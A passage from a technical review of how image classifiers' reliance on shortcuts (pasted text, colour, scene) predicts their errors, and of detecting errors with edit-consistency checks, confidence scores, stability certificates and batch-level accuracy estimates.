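The most direct test of whether a failed invariance predicts unreliability comes from Mohammad and Younis. They measured each model's reliance on text by pasting a misleading word onto pictures, then tested the models on real photographs of objects with handwritten stickers that named something else. Models that relied more on the pasted word were misled more by the stickers. The rank correlation was 0.76 across 30 models, and 0.93 across nine that were not used to design the measure.

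Models that relied more on the scene also reported absent objects more often in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 models. Accounting for each model's tendency to answer "yes" hardly changed the correlation. On another collection, chosen to make models report absent objects, the tendency to answer "yes" predicted errors better than reliance on the scene did (0.70 against 0.59). All these tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, so the results don't show that reliance on colour would predict a classifier's errors equally well.

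Mohammad and Younis combine reliance with frequency in a simple formula:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of cases in which the feature misleads

How much a classifier's reliance on colour reduces its reliability depends on how often unusual colours occur where it is used. Suppose its error rate is 10% for dogs of usual colours and 40 percentage points higher for dogs of unusual colours. If 2% of the dogs it classifies have an unusual colour, the predicted error rate is 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 10.8%. If half do, it is 30%.

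They used this formula to choose among 21 models for sets of questions that were mostly misleading. On new pictures from two collections, the chosen model had an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. On a third collection, where most of the misleading questions caused few errors, using the formula did not clearly improve the results. A developer therefore needs to measure both how much the classifier relies on a feature and how often that feature misleads in use.

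### Disagreement as a warning during use

A system in use could edit each incoming image, run the classifier again and raise a warning if the label changes. In the example of 1,000 images, this would flag 120. The original label was wrong for 60 of these, so half the warnings would be false. The system would also miss 140 of the 200 wrong labels, because the classifier gave the same wrong answer after the shift.

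A warning like this must also be compared with the confidence score, which takes no extra computing. Kalita and Singh compared the two in 201 evaluations on everyday and medical pictures, using six mild edits: rotation, blur, JPEG compression, noise, and changes of brightness and contrast. Their consistency score combined the share of unchanged labels with the change in confidence. On undamaged pictures, it detected errors less well than confidence alone in every family of models, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

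The condition on the margin explains why. A mild edit usually changes the label only when the margin is small, and the classifier's original output already shows whether it is. Among pictures with similar margins, the size of the change in the scores was almost useless for finding errors. Ranking answers by this change placed a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

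Consistency did help when something had distorted the confidence. It detected errors better than the margin did on noisy pictures, but not on pictures damaged in other ways. It also distinguished attacked pictures from clean ones. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255, consistency ranked an attacked picture as more suspicious than a clean one 83% of the time, compared with 37% for confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then succeeds much less often.

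Shortcuts can distort confidence too. Mohammad and Younis tested models on pictures with pasted text that said a visible object was absent. When the text caused errors, the models' average confidence was still 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. An edit aimed at a known shortcut might catch such errors. For example, if a developer knows that a classifier relies on a dog's colour, the system could recolour each dog and check whether the label changes. None of Kalita and Singh's six edits does this, so their negative result doesn't rule out this approach.

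If the aim is only to know whether mild edits would change a label, Kalita and Singh offer a cheaper method. With 999 unlabelled pictures, it works as follows:

1. The developer applies the six edits to each picture and records √2 times the largest change in its scores.
2. The developer sorts the 999 results and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold.
3. In use, the system certifies a new picture as stable if its margin is above the threshold.

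If the new pictures come from the same source as the 999, on average at most 5% of them will be certified and still change label under one of the edits. The system can certify a new picture without editing it. But the certificate covers only stability, and for one set of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found that many of the classifiers' wrong predictions were stable.

A developer may also want to know whether accuracy has dropped across a whole batch of unlabelled pictures. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures for this, none of which uses edited pictures. The best ones generally checked for both high confidence and a wide spread of predicted classes. A classifier that confidently assigns nearly every picture to a few classes has probably lost accuracy, unless the pictures really show only those classes.

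All such measures use the classifier's own outputs, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that the classifier's biases grow when the pictures change. The paper proposes combining the classifier's predictions with those of an outside foundation model, then measuring how closely the classifier agrees with the combined predictions. This gave better accuracy estimates in the paper's tests, though a mistake that both models share would still count as agreement.
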